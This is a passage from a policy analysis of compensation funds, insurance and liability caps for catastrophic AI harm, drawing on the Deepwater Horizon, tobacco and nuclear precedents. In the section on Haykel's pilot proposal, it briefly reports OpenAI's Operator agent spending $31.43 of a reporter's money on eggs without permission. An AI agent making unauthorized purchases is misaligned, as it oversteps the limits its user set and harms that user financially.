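### Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010, an explosion on the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig killed 11 workers, and a BP well released more than 100 million gallons of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. At the time, the Oil Pollution Act limited damages for an offshore well to $75 million on top of cleanup costs, but BP agreed to waive the limit. The Congressional Research Service puts the total paid by BP and the other responsible companies at about $67 billion in 2018 dollars. Because the companies paid cleanup costs and victims directly, those payments did not count against the oil spill fund's cap on a single incident. The present cap of $1.5 billion would cover about 2 percent of the $67 billion.

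Some of BP's money went to victims through the Gulf Coast Claims Facility. BP had agreed with the White House to commit $20 billion to claims and other costs. Kenneth Feinberg, the lawyer who had run the fund for victims of the September 11 attacks, opened the facility in August 2010. Claimants could take an interim payment for losses so far and keep the right to sue, or take a final payment and give up that right. Those who had already received emergency money could also choose a quick final payment of $5,000 for an individual or $25,000 for a business without submitting more documents.

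The quick payment helped people who needed cash and could not easily prove their losses, but it also encouraged them to give up their claims before anyone knew how long the damage would last. BP was paying Feinberg's firm, and in 2011 a federal judge ordered the facility to stop describing itself as independent of BP.

The facility paid about $6.2 billion to more than 220,000 people and businesses before a court-supervised settlement replaced it in 2012. An outside audit found that the facility had wrongly rejected or underpaid about 7,300 claimants, who then received another $64 million. The settlement relied more on presuming that the spill had caused a loss. Some businesses qualified if they were close enough to the coast, and others if their revenue had fallen and recovered in a specified pattern. BP later objected that it was paying for losses the spill had not caused, but an appeals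 court held it to the agreement.

BP financed both systems without help from competitors or taxpayers, so its bill rose with the number and size of the claims. Paying victims outside the courtroom therefore did not weaken deterrence much. The larger danger was that people would settle for less than their losses.

BP also paid a civil penalty under the Clean Water Act. The maximum was $1,100 for each barrel spilled, or $4,300 if the spiller was grossly negligent. A judge found BP grossly negligent and put the spill at 3.19 million barrels, which made the maximum penalty $13.7 billion. BP settled for $5.5 billion. Transocean, which owned the rig, paid $1 billion, and Anadarko, which owned part of the well, paid $159.5 million.

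Such penalties would normally have gone to the oil spill fund, but in 2012 Congress passed the RESTORE Act, which sends 80 percent of the *Deepwater Horizon* penalties to a trust fund for the Gulf coast. That comes to about $5.3 billion before interest.

| Use under the RESTORE Act | Share | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for five Gulf states and their coastal communities | 35% | $1.9 billion |
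| Ecosystem restoration chosen by a federal and state council | 30% | $1.6 billion |
| State plans, with more money for areas the spill hit hardest | 30% | $1.6 billion |
| Federal science and monitoring program | 2.5% | $130 million |
| Research centers in the five states | 2.5% | $130 million |

The remaining fifth still goes to the oil spill fund and makes up the $76 million a year that the Congressional Research Service expects the fund to receive through 2031.

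The RESTORE Act changed who received BP's penalty but did not increase it or prevent the spill. The deterrent effect came from a penalty per barrel that BP knew before it drilled. The trust fund met a need that individual claims could not. Restoring a marsh benefits a whole coast, but a marsh has no owner with a business loss to document.

### Paying for prevention and research

The research centers' share shows that a penalty for past harm can pay for research that helps prevent or repair future harm. Weil's proposed safety fund would do the same for AI after near misses, when the people who were endangered have no losses to compensate.

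A fund that supports research as well as paying victims has to decide which comes first. Suppose a fund with $1 billion spends $600 million on safety research, and an incident then produces $700 million in valid claims. The fund has $400 million left, so it can pay only 57 cents on the dollar. A statute could prevent this by requiring the fund to hold a reserve for claims and spend only the surplus on research.

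Another difficulty is that near-miss awards would provide income irregularly. If a fund spent the $1.5 billion from the clinical-trial example at once, laboratories would expand and then have to lay people off. If it invested the money and spent 4 percent a year, it could support $60 million of research annually as long as its investments earned enough to cover the spending.

The fund's money may also replace existing government spending. If a government spends $60 million a year on AI safety research and stops when the fund opens, the fund has in effect paid for something else in the budget. A statute can make grants conditional on the government maintaining its earlier spending, but a later legislature can repeal the condition.

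Some evidence suggests that settlement money can pay for effective prevention. The 1998 tobacco settlement created a foundation that ran "truth," a national advertising campaign against youth smoking. Matthew Farrelly and colleagues (2005) estimated that the campaign accounted for about 22 percent of the decline in youth smoking between 1999 and 2002. They inferred this from how much the advertising young people received varied from place to place, so the estimate is less certain than one from a randomized experiment.

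The tobacco companies had also negotiated limits on the foundation. The agreement prohibited it from vilifying them, and one company sued over the advertisements and lost. The companies' largest payments to the foundation stopped after 2003, because the agreement required further payments only if its signatories kept at least 99.05 percent of the cigarette market. A fund for AI safety research would risk similar restrictions and loss of funding if developers could negotiate its mission or the conditions for financing it.

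### How the tobacco money went elsewhere

The foundation received only a small part of the settlement. Most of it went to the participating states, which had sued over the cost of treating smokers. The agreement did not say how they had to spend the money. Congress could have set conditions, because the federal government had paid much of the states' Medicaid costs and had a claim to part of the recovery. In 1999, Congress gave up that claim and let the states use the money as they liked.

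The US Government Accountability Office later examined the states' allocations for fiscal years 2000 through 2005. About 30 percent went to health, 23 percent to budget shortfalls and 3.5 percent to tobacco control. North Carolina used some of its money to help tobacco farmers modernize the barns where they cured their crop.

Little had changed by fiscal 2024. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group, estimated that states would collect about $26 billion that year from tobacco settlements and tobacco taxes combined. They budgeted about $730 million for preventing smoking and helping people quit, less than 3 percent of the total and less than a quarter of what the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended. The 3 percent figure exaggerates how much settlement money the states diverted, because they had never promised to spend all their tobacco taxes this way, but the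 comparison with the recommended level does not depend on revenue.

Some states also sold investors the right to future settlement payments. Because the companies' payments depend on how many cigarettes they sell, investors do worse when people smoke less. States that still rely on the payments also receive less when smoking falls, which gives them a conflict of interest. An AI fund could have the same problem if its income rose with sales of the systems it was supposed to make safer.

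The diversion did not change what the companies owed, so the public lost prevention rather than deterrence. The states' choices were also mostly legal, and although an audit can show where money went, it cannot recover money that the legislature had the right to spend.

The strongest safeguard is to put the money where the legislature cannot take it by ordinary statute. In 2000, Oklahoma's voters amended the state constitution to create an endowment for tobacco settlement money. The endowment now receives 75 percent of each year's payment, and its board can spend only the earnings. Minnesota, which had settled separately, created its endowments by ordinary statute, and in 2003 its legislature abolished them to help close a budget deficit.

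An earmark is weaker than a constitutional trust but still useful. The statute for the oil spill fund, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund* (2026), limits spending to purposes such as removing oil and paying related claims. After the *Deepwater Horizon* spill, Alabama had to spend its RESTORE Act money on approved projects for the coast's environment and economy, but the $1 billion it received from BP for economic losses had no such restriction. The state borrowed against the BP money and used most of the proceeds to repay earlier debts and support Medicaid.

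When states and local governments settled with Johnson & Johnson and three drug distributors over opioids in 2021, they required at least 85 percent of the money to go toward dealing with the opioid epidemic. A broad list of permitted uses would weaken such a rule. If an AI fund could pay for "technology," a legislature could use the money to replace office computers. An auditor could more easily enforce a narrower purpose, such as testing advanced AI systems for dangerous capabilities.

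Audits are most useful when someone has a duty to act on them. The claims facility's audit led to payments because it identified particular people the facility had treated wrongly. A safety fund could publish every grant and its purpose, and a court could order repayment of any money spent on something else. Someone would need standing to request that order, which taxpayers usually lack in federal court.

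### Proposed funds for AI

Proposals for AI compensation funds mostly aim to pay victims whom courts would leave with nothing. Their effect on deterrence depends on how much a developer saves by making its own system safer. Suppose 20 equally large developers pay into a fund, and one of them causes $10 million of harm a year. It could halve that harm by spending $2 million on safety. If it pays for its own harm, the change saves it $5 million, so it spends the money. If all 20 developers share the cost equally, the change saves it only $250,000, so it has no financial reason to spend $2 million.

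Erdélyi and Erdélyi propose "AI guarantee schemes," modeled on the funds that protect depositors when banks fail. They worry that AI systems can fail in ways nobody could have foreseen. The law usually does not hold a defendant responsible for unforeseeable harm, so victims may lose in court. The schemes would pay in such cases, and when a suit would be too complicated or expensive. A claimant who accepted an award would give up the right to sue.

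All developers and manufacturers in a given field, such as healthcare or finance, would have to contribute before any accident, at rates that reflected their risk. Erdélyi and Erdélyi reject a flat rate, despite its simplicity, because it would discourage carelessness less and be unfair to safer companies. If the 20 developers' rates followed their expected harm, the one in the example would save $5 million by making its system safer.

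For unforeseeable harm, the scheme would add to deterrence, since under the existing rules the developer might pay nothing. But it is hard to see how it would set an accurate price for a failure nobody can foresee. The rate would have to depend on rough signs of risk, such as how much autonomy a system has or how thoroughly the developer has tested it.

By contrast, people with good legal claims who choose the fund because a lawsuit would be expensive would waive claims that the developer might otherwise have had to pay. Erdélyi and Erdélyi observe that insurers in some no-fault systems can recover from the wrongdoer, though this makes the process slower and more expensive, but their outline does not give the guarantee schemes that right. Adding it would preserve deterrence in these cases even if the levy was inaccurate.

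They also propose a change to negligence law that would weaken deterrence. In the usual formula, a defendant is negligent if *P × L > B*, where *P* is the probability of harm, *L* is the loss and *B* is the cost of the precaution. They would add *U*, the social value of AI innovation, so that a developer would be negligent only if *P × L > B + U*. Suppose a precaution costs $6,000 and prevents $10,000 of expected harm, so the developer should take it. If a court credits the developer with $5,000 of social value, the right side becomes $11,000 and skipping the precaution is no longer negligent, even though the system would have been just as useful with it. Including *U* makes sense only to the extent that the precaution would reduce that value.

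Tracy Pearl's narrower proposal, as Erdélyi and Erdélyi describe it, would have the US agency responsible for vehicle safety run a fund for people hurt in crashes of automated vehicles, at least until the courts had worked out how to handle such cases. Buyers and sellers would both pay a tax on each sale. The fund would fully compensate injuries and deaths but would not cover property damage. Victims could either accept its offer and waive their claims or refuse it and sue.

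Like other flat levies, a uniform sales tax would preserve little deterrence. Suppose two manufacturers each sell 100,000 cars a year. The first company's cars cause $50 million of injuries and the second's cause $10 million. A tax of $300 a car would cover the total, but it would collect $30 million from each company's sales. Rates of $500 for the first and $100 for the second would collect the amount of harm each company's cars cause. A manufacturer with many cars on the road soon builds up the crash record needed to set such rates.

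Pearl would instead rely partly on cooperation. Manufacturers could choose whether to join, and those that did would have to share data and take part in programs to improve vehicle design. This might make cars safer by letting manufacturers learn from each other's crashes. But unless those programs could compel a manufacturer to fix a known fault, its main financial reasons to fix it would be to avoid lost sales, government penalties and suits by victims who refused the fund's money. Victims would have little reason to refuse if the fund offered them full compensation.

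The third proposal comes from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares three ways to handle harm from AI agents (systems that act with little supervision): ordinary liability, legal immunity in return for safety measures, and no-fault compensation. It does not design a specific fund. A no-fault fund would only have to verify that a harm occurred and was of a kind it covered, so victims would not need to investigate how an agent made a decision or which company in the supply chain was to blame.

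Haykel acknowledges that pure no-fault compensation could lead developers to spend too little on safety. Voluntary membership would make the problem worse, because the safest developers might leave to avoid subsidizing the others. Contributions would then rise for those that stayed, and more would leave. Compulsory membership would stop developers from leaving, but the incentive to be careful would return only if the fund charged riskier developers more or recovered its payments from the developer responsible. Haykel doubts that there is enough data to set risk-based rates yet and suggests a federal system for reporting incidents.

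He also suggests starting with a pilot for a single use, such as AI agents that handle money. The pilot would cover unauthorized transactions above a minimum amount. The minimum would save administrative costs but exclude cases like one he describes from February 2025, when OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission. Nobody will sue over $31, so if the same fault affected a million customers, the developer could cause $31 million of harm and owe almost nothing. The fund could leave small losses uncompensated and still charge the developer for the total.

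Haykel looks to hybrid systems to keep deterrence. One model is no-fault car insurance, under which people with severe injuries can still sue. This would preserve the incentive to prevent the worst harms to individuals but not the many smaller ones. Another model is the oil spill fund. It would preserve the most deterrence if the law did not copy the limit on the spiller's liability, because the developer would owe the full amount whatever the size of each loss.

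Haykel also mentions giving a developer immunity in return for passing outside audits and joining a no-fault fund. This would be close to the vaccine program, with auditors in place of drug regulators. The developer would have a financial reason to pass the audit but little reason to deal with dangers the auditors had missed. Haykel warns that methods for testing AI systems are immature and that an audit can become obsolete before its term ends. Until testing improves, a fund that pays victims quickly and preserves their claims against the developer would be safer than one that offers immunity.

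## Making sure the money exists

Suppose an AI system causes $200 billion of losses and the developer responsible can pay only $40 billion. A compensation fund that relies on that developer can pay victims only 20 cents for each dollar of losses, and the fund may collect even less than that $40 billion. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out that most of an AI startup's assets are software, reputation and skilled staff, which are hard to turn into cash when a company fails. A startup might raise new capital after a disaster, but its investors might also pull out.

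The fund needs another $160 billion to pay everyone in full. Suppose the developer has four rivals, each also able to pay $40 billion. A legislature could seek the missing money from four sources.

| Remedy | How it works | Money toward the missing $160 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | Developers must buy cover before they deploy a system | About $20 billion at most |
| Prepaid levy | Developers pay into the fund every year | About $10 billion after ten years |
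| Retrospective pool | Rivals pay after the accident | $160 billion, if all four pay everything they have |
| State guarantee | The government pays what nobody else can | $160 billion from taxpayers |

The insurance figure is the most that one company could buy from commercial insurers, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* The levy figure assumes that each of the five developers has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing such a loss. The expected shortfall is $160 million a year for each developer, or $800 million in total. A fund that collected this amount each year and earned 4 percent a year would take about 56 years to reach $160 billion. To get there in 20 years, it would have to charge each developer almost seven times as much. A levy equal to the expected shortfall is the right price for the risk, but it would leave the fund far too small for decades.

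A retrospective pool collects from companies after a disaster, so it doesn't have to build up money first, but those companies may be in trouble by then. A government can borrow $160 billion quickly, but if it offers its guarantee for free, developers have no added reason to be careful. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that a free guarantee already exists, because no government can credibly promise to leave disaster victims without help.

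### How the nuclear industry would pay

The US nuclear industry combines compulsory insurance with a pool that reactor operators pay into after an accident. In the 1950s, most utilities refused to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits what the industry owes after an accident and sets in advance who pays. In 2024 Congress extended the system for new reactors to the end of 2065.

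Under the act, the reactor's owner takes on all the liability to the public, even if a supplier caused the accident. After a severe release of radiation, the owner must also give up most of its legal defenses. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives these amounts as of July 2025:

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's insurance | American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies | $500 million per site |
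| Retrospective premiums | Owners of 95 reactors, about $158 million for each reactor | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge of 5 percent | The same owners, about $7.9 million for each reactor | $0.75 billion |
| Total | | About $16.3 billion |

The 95 reactors include one that has closed but still belongs to the pool. In 2025, $500 million of insurance cost an average of about $1.1 million for a site with a single reactor. Owners pay nothing toward the retrospective premiums until an accident somewhere costs more than the first layer can cover.

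The second layer would take more than six years to collect, because the whole industry would supply about $2.3 billion a year. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) notes that an owner has to pay at most $24.7 million a year for each reactor, which protects owners from a sudden bill but may delay payments to victims. Once payments exceed 15 percent of the available funds, a federal court must approve a plan for deciding which claims come first.

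If losses exceed the cap, Congress must decide whether to provide more. The act sets out a procedure for this but names no source of money. Victims therefore have only a promise that Congress will consider compensating them for losses above the cap.

Claims from the worst US nuclear accident so far stayed well within the first layer. When a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, insurers had $140 million available. Their adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had left the area and asked them to return any unspent money, which some did. The insurers also replaced lost wages for more than 600 individuals and families, and later settled a class action over economic losses. By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, they had paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

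Three Mile Island showed that insurance already in place can pay people within days. But no accident has ever triggered the retrospective premiums, and owners might struggle to pay them after a disaster that led regulators to close reactors across the country.

The cap is also low compared with losses from the worst nuclear accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, caused the public more than $90 billion in losses, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. If three reactors at one American site released radiation at once, each would count separately for the retrospective premiums, and the limit would be $47.8 billion.

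### Does the cap weaken deterrence?

Critics call the cap an unjustified subsidy because it spares the industry the full cost of a major accident. Supporters reply that it comes with assured compensation, which victims might get later or not at all through ordinary lawsuits. Both can be right, since the same arrangement can help victims of moderate accidents while subsidizing the companies that might cause extreme ones.

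The size of the subsidy depends on how likely an extreme accident is. Suppose a reactor has a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected loss above the $16.3 billion cap is then about $837,000 a year, not far below the average premium for a single-reactor site. If the chance is one in a million, the expected loss is about $84,000. Trout and colleagues note that the system has earned the government a modest profit. That is weak evidence against a subsidy, because a guarantee against a rare disaster usually earns money until the disaster happens.

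The nuclear cap can shield most of a utility's assets from liability, so it does not fit well with the defense that caps change little because a company can never lose more than it has. Suppose a utility worth $10 billion owns one reactor, and an accident there causes $100 billion of harm. Under ordinary strict liability, the utility would lose all $10 billion. Under Price-Anderson, its insurer pays the first $500 million and the utility owes about $166 million, the same as the owner of every other reactor. The utility also loses the reactor and must clean up the site, but its liability to the public is more than 98 percent lower.

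Strict safety regulation can make up for much of that lost incentive. Weil argues that it could not do so for AI, because regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe but nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems safe. He therefore thinks the nuclear model does not suit AI, and wants developers or their private insurers to carry the risk of extreme losses. He says the nuclear model makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is compensation.

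The $200 billion example supports him, at least if a legislature copied the nuclear amounts. With five developers in the pool, the insurance and the retrospective premiums would come to about $1.3 billion, less than 1 percent of the loss. The developer responsible would owe $166 million even though it could have paid $40 billion. Price-Anderson raises a useful sum only because it collects premiums for 95 reactors.

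Without a cap, the victims still receive only $40 billion plus any insurance. Weil would require insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither buy it nor raise enough capital to insure itself could not deploy the model. His approach gives the developer much more reason to prevent the disaster, but it does not supply the missing $160 billion.

### Do members of a pool watch one another?

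Nuclear operators monitor one another closely, mostly through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body that inspects plants and spreads good practice. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) describes a case in which INPO repeatedly warned a utility's executives about safety, without effect. INPO then took the unusual step of sharing the warnings with the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

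Insurance supports this system. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by its customers, covers damage to the plants themselves and requires its members to join INPO. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more to insure those it rates as riskier. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, these ratings correlate with the federal regulator's reports and INPO's safety index.

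It is harder to show that the retrospective premiums cause the monitoring. Congress introduced them in 1975, but the industry did not found INPO until after Three Mile Island. Owners also owe the same premium whether their reactor is safe or dangerous. Trout names other reasons for the industry's self-regulation, including peer pressure, fragile public trust and the constant threat of government action. An accident anywhere could turn the public against every plant, which might cost an owner far more than $166 million.

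AI developers could face a similar loss of public trust after a disaster, but they compete directly in a fast-moving market and have more to hide from one another than utilities serving different regions do. The nuclear record shows that companies can police one another, though it gives little reason to think that sharing the bill for a disaster would be enough to make them do it.

### Capped liability and compulsory insurance for AI

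Trout would adapt the nuclear model to AI with a much higher cap. His rule would apply to "critical AI occurrences", events that cause a catastrophic loss or easily could have. A statute could define them by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the weapons involved or the infrastructure affected. The developer's liability for such an event would be:

- **strict**, so that it could not escape by showing that it had been careful, though it could still argue that a claimant had wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit the damage
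- **exclusive**, so that victims could sue only the developer and not the other businesses that supplied or used the system
- **limited** to a fixed maximum, with compulsory insurance

Exclusive liability lets insurers offer one company more coverage, because they don't also have to cover the rest of the supply chain for the same accident. It also reduces litigation. The drawback is that businesses using the system have less reason to be careful, although a statute could let the developer recover money from a careless one afterward.

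Trout would set the cap well above what developers can pay. He doubts that a cap far above $200 billion would make them more careful, though it might make them do less. With a $200 billion cap, the developer in the example would owe the entire loss. It could pay $40 billion and its insurance another $20 billion, which together would cover 30% of the loss. The cap barely weakens deterrence, because the developer would run out of money long before reaching it. But paying every victim in full would take eight times as much compulsory insurance.

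Trout gives other reasons for compulsory insurance besides compensation. The developers that build powerful systems first may be those that most underestimate the danger, and a premium makes them pay for that danger before anything goes wrong. An insurer with a large sum at stake has reason to inspect its customers, fund safety research and lobby for stricter rules.

He later changed his mind about which of these reasons matters most. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, he noted that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had hundreds of billions of dollars in net assets in 2025. A $20 billion liability would not bankrupt them, though it might bankrupt a startup. He concluded that insurance could do more good by correcting overconfidence, competitive pressure and neglect of safety research than by adding money.

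His later proposal is correspondingly narrow. It would require only a few frontier developers to insure, and only against specified catastrophes, but each policy would have to cover perhaps $2 billion or more. Insurers could not exclude failures of critical infrastructure or attacks with biological and other unconventional weapons. Developers could not use a "captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent company, because it adds no outside scrutiny and may add no outside money.

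Insurers told Trout that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover for an annual premium of 6 to 10 percent of the maximum payout, or $18 million to $30 million for $300 million of cover. He expects the market to fail much above $500 million, so his $2 billion requirement would need a new institution. He would encourage developers to form a mutual, which would return any surplus to them and give them a shared interest in safety research. If they refused, the government could force insurance companies to create a joint pool, as it did for nuclear power. Either arrangement would give victims in the example only $2 billion more, or 1 percent of the loss, so the main use of compulsory insurance at that size would be to pay an insurer to monitor the developer.

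It is uncertain how well insurers would do this. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Trout replies to Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who doubt that insurers will price AI cover in a way that encourages companies to reduce risk. His best evidence comes from nuclear power. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in every 400 years of reactor operation. A government-commissioned study had put it at once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' estimate more accurate.

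Insurers do much worse with dangers they have not thought of. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, they included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and afterward they excluded terrorism or raised prices steeply. Chicago's O'Hare Airport had to pay over 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. A law that relies on private insurance must therefore plan for the possibility that insurers will withdraw after the first catastrophe, just when developers need to renew.

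### What insurers cover now

Most insurance for AI losses today is unintentional. Trout and colleagues report that most of insurers' exposure comes from cyber, professional and general liability policies that don't mention AI. Insurers may have to pay under these policies even though they never charged for the risk. Policyholders cannot rely on this cover lasting, because more insurers are adding AI exclusions. In late 2025, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, was preparing to issue exclusions for generative AI.

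Existing insurance would cover very little of the harm from a catastrophe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* says that policies almost certainly already exclude warlike acts, radiation and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also limit the payment for any single claim. If a policy pays at most $5 million for one error, 50 lawsuits over that error would share the $5 million.

Insurers particularly fear one fault that hits many customers at once. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of business deployments, so a defect in one model could produce thousands of claims on the same day. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses from failures at these suppliers while learning to measure the risk. They believe businesses could buy billions of dollars of explicit AI cover by 2030 if the industry shared data and agreed on standards.

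That timetable is optimistic. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* observes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a reliable way to verify customers' security. CSIS recommends that the federal government start with a database of AI incidents, because insurers cannot set prices without knowing how often losses occur and how large they are.

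Catastrophe bonds could add some money from outside the insurance industry. Investors put up the full amount in advance, earn interest, and lose their money if the specified disaster happens. The cash is therefore certain to exist, but raising it this way is expensive, and the bonds supply only about 0.5 percent of cyber cover.

Punitive damages raise a separate difficulty, because some states forbid companies to insure against them. In *Lazenby v. Universal Underwriters* (1964), the Tennessee Supreme Court allowed a driver's insurer to pay punitive damages. The California Supreme Court confirmed in *PPG Industries v. Transamerica* (1999) that the state's public policy forbids such insurance, because a wrongdoer who can pass the penalty to an insurer escapes punishment.

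California's reasoning is less persuasive for Weil's near-miss awards, which would charge for risk and would not require malice. A developer would still pay for risk through its premiums if the insurer charged more for riskier systems, but insurance at a uniform premium would remove much of the incentive to reduce risk.

The rule also determines how large an award a court can enforce. The developer in the example can pay $60 billion with insurance and $40 billion without it, so barring insurance for punitive damages would cut by a third the size of the largest catastrophe that near-miss awards can fully charge for. Trout and colleagues mention limiting or banning punitive damages as a way to make AI liability easier to insure, but that would give up Weil's method of charging for catastrophes that never reach a court. A legislature that adopts near-miss awards should state whether insurance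 may cover them, and it could allow coverage only under policies with premiums based on risk.

### Government insurance with fees set by forecasters

For losses too large for any insurer, Trout proposes an AI Disaster Insurance Program. Every developer that trained a model above a certain size would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. In return, the government would cover the losses from specified disasters. A government agency would estimate how much harm each disaster would do, and experts, including the developers' own, would estimate its likelihood in regular surveys.

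Experts might answer carelessly, and developers have a reason to understate the risk. Trout would reward effort and honesty with a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. An answer earns a bonus if it is more common than the group predicted.

Suppose 30 percent of the experts say that a model has more than a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, but the group had predicted that only 20 percent would. That answer scores ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41, and the opposite answer scores ln(0.70/0.80), or about −0.13. The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes the risk is high will usually expect more people to share that view than the rest of the group does, so an honest answer offers the best chance of a bonus.

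A developer might still gain more from a lower fee than from any bonus. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee and making sure that most of the experts are independent. He would also fine developers that colluded and reward people who reported them. Even if a developer's answers don't affect its own fee, however, it might exaggerate its rivals' risks because it would gain if they had to pay more.

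Suppose each developer in the $200 billion example trains one large model a year, with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing the loss, and the government covers only the $160 billion the developer cannot pay. The annual fee is 0.1 percent of that amount, or $160 million. A developer that halved its risk would save $80 million a year, provided the experts knew about the improvement. The statute should make developers pay first from their own assets. If the government also covered the other $40 billion, the developer would no longer have that sum at stake, and an accurate fee would rise to $200 million.

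The saving also depends on the survey covering each developer's safeguards. Trout's sample question is how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of computing power. A fee based only on computing power would have the same fault as the government's old nuclear fees, because a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one.

Some of the fees would pay for safety research. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add to their contributions under a formula called quadratic financing. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If four developers each give $1 million, the total is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)², or $16 million, of which the government provides $12 million. If one developer gives $4 million alone, the government adds nothing.

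This formula discourages free riding, because a developer's contribution attracts more public money when others also support the project. It also favors research that many companies find useful. But a developer could secretly divide its $4 million among four contributors and collect $12 million of public money. Collusion would be tempting with only five developers who all know each other, and the government would have to check who was behind each contribution.

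The five developers' fees would total $800 million a year, so the government would have to pay nearly all of a $160 billion claim by borrowing or raising taxes. In effect, the program is a tax on risk combined with a state guarantee. For human extinction it is only a tax, because no government would remain to pay anyone. Trout acknowledges that the survey method and the matching formula need more testing.

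### Making rivals pay the rest

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that if a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all of it, the other frontier developers would have to cover the remainder. He took the idea from state guaranty associations, through which insurance companies pay the customers of an insurer that fails.

A formula based on factors such as computing power and AI revenue would set each rival's share according to its risk. In the example, equal shares would be $40 billion each. If the formula instead assigned the four rivals 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, they would owe $64 billion, $48 billion, $32 billion and $16 billion. Since each has only $40 billion, the two riskiest would go bankrupt, and victims would still be owed $32 billion. Charging that sum to the other two would take all the money they had left and bankrupt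 even the safest company in the industry.

A retrospective pool of five companies therefore needs a limit on each member's payments, even if the limit leaves some losses unpaid. Spreading the payments over time would also help. If each of the four rivals paid at most $4 billion a year, together they could cover $160 billion in ten years out of future earnings. The government could lend the fund money to pay victims sooner, but it would lose some of that loan if a rival failed before it finished paying.

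The developer that caused the disaster loses $40 billion with or without this rule, so the rule gives it no direct reason to take more care. Friedman expects the pressure to come from its rivals, who would have reason to demand outside audits, share tools for detecting dangerous behavior and form a mutual that charged risky members more. In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, he adds that the companies could find better ways to reduce their shared risk than a regulator could prescribe.

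Free riding would weaken this pressure. With a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of disaster and equal shares, one developer's risk costs each rival $40 million a year. Suppose an inspection program costing $50 million a year would halve that risk. Each rival would save $20 million, so none would pay for the program alone, even though together they would save $80 million. They need an organization that can make every member contribute, as INPO does in the nuclear industry.

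The same organization could become a cartel. Developers that can lawfully agree to delay a dangerous model might also agree to delay a cheap one. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably survive under existing antitrust law, but he suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt. A narrow exemption would be safer. It could cover test results, incident reports and security methods but not prices or release dates, and it could require a regulator to approve any joint delay.

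Under Friedman's simplest rule, the rivals start paying only after the developer responsible has exhausted its own resources. But bankrupting that developer could be harmful if it is close to an important safety discovery, or if a less careful company or a foreign competitor buys its technology. He therefore considers having the rivals pay all damages above a fixed threshold. With a threshold of $20 billion, a developer worth $40 billion would survive with $20 billion, but it would also have half as much to lose from a disaster. He suggests treating the rivals' payments as a loan that the developer must repay, which would restore much of its incentive to prevent one.

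None of this matters unless courts hold developers liable, as Friedman acknowledges. Rivals will not spend money to avoid liability they never expect to face.

### New entrants and foreign developers

A startup can create as much risk as an established company while having far less to lose. If a startup worth $1 billion caused the $200 billion loss, the five established companies would owe $199 billion under shared residual liability, almost everything they have. They would therefore have good reason to inspect the startup, but also to keep it out of the market. Startups would also be exposed to other companies' accidents. If the formula assigned a startup 5 percent of a $160 billion shortfall, it would owe $8 billion and fail because of an accident it had nothing to do with.

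Exempting small developers protects them from that bill but also exempts some dangerous ones. The nuclear industry's retrospective premiums apply only to reactors of at least 100 megawatts. The Congressional Research Service describes a proposed plant with up to six 77-megawatt reactors, which would owe no retrospective premiums even though its total capacity could reach 462 megawatts. Friedman expects smaller AI models to become dangerous as methods improve, so a threshold based on model size would have a similar weakness. It would be better to include any developer whose models show dangerous capabilities in testing, and to limit its share of another company's losses to a fraction of its own revenue.

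Foreign developers are harder to collect from. If one of the four rivals were abroad and refused to pay, each of the other three would owe about $53 billion instead of $40 billion. If the foreign company caused the disaster itself and kept its assets at home, domestic companies might have to pay for nearly all of it. That risk would give them a reason to move abroad. Weil acknowledges that liability alone does not solve this problem. He thinks a treaty under which the United States and China enforced each other's court judgments would help a lot but may not be feasible.

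A country can act alone by requiring foreign developers to buy insurance or deposit money before they sell there. This works for a company that wants local customers, but not for one that publishes its model for anyone to download or one whose system causes harm from abroad.

An international agreement on nuclear accidents requires each member country to set up its own compensation system and to contribute when the cost of another member's accident exceeds a set amount. Countries can therefore agree to share such costs, but the sums are small. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates that the agreement would add about $57 million for an accident in the United States.

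## Applying the steps to an advanced AI incident

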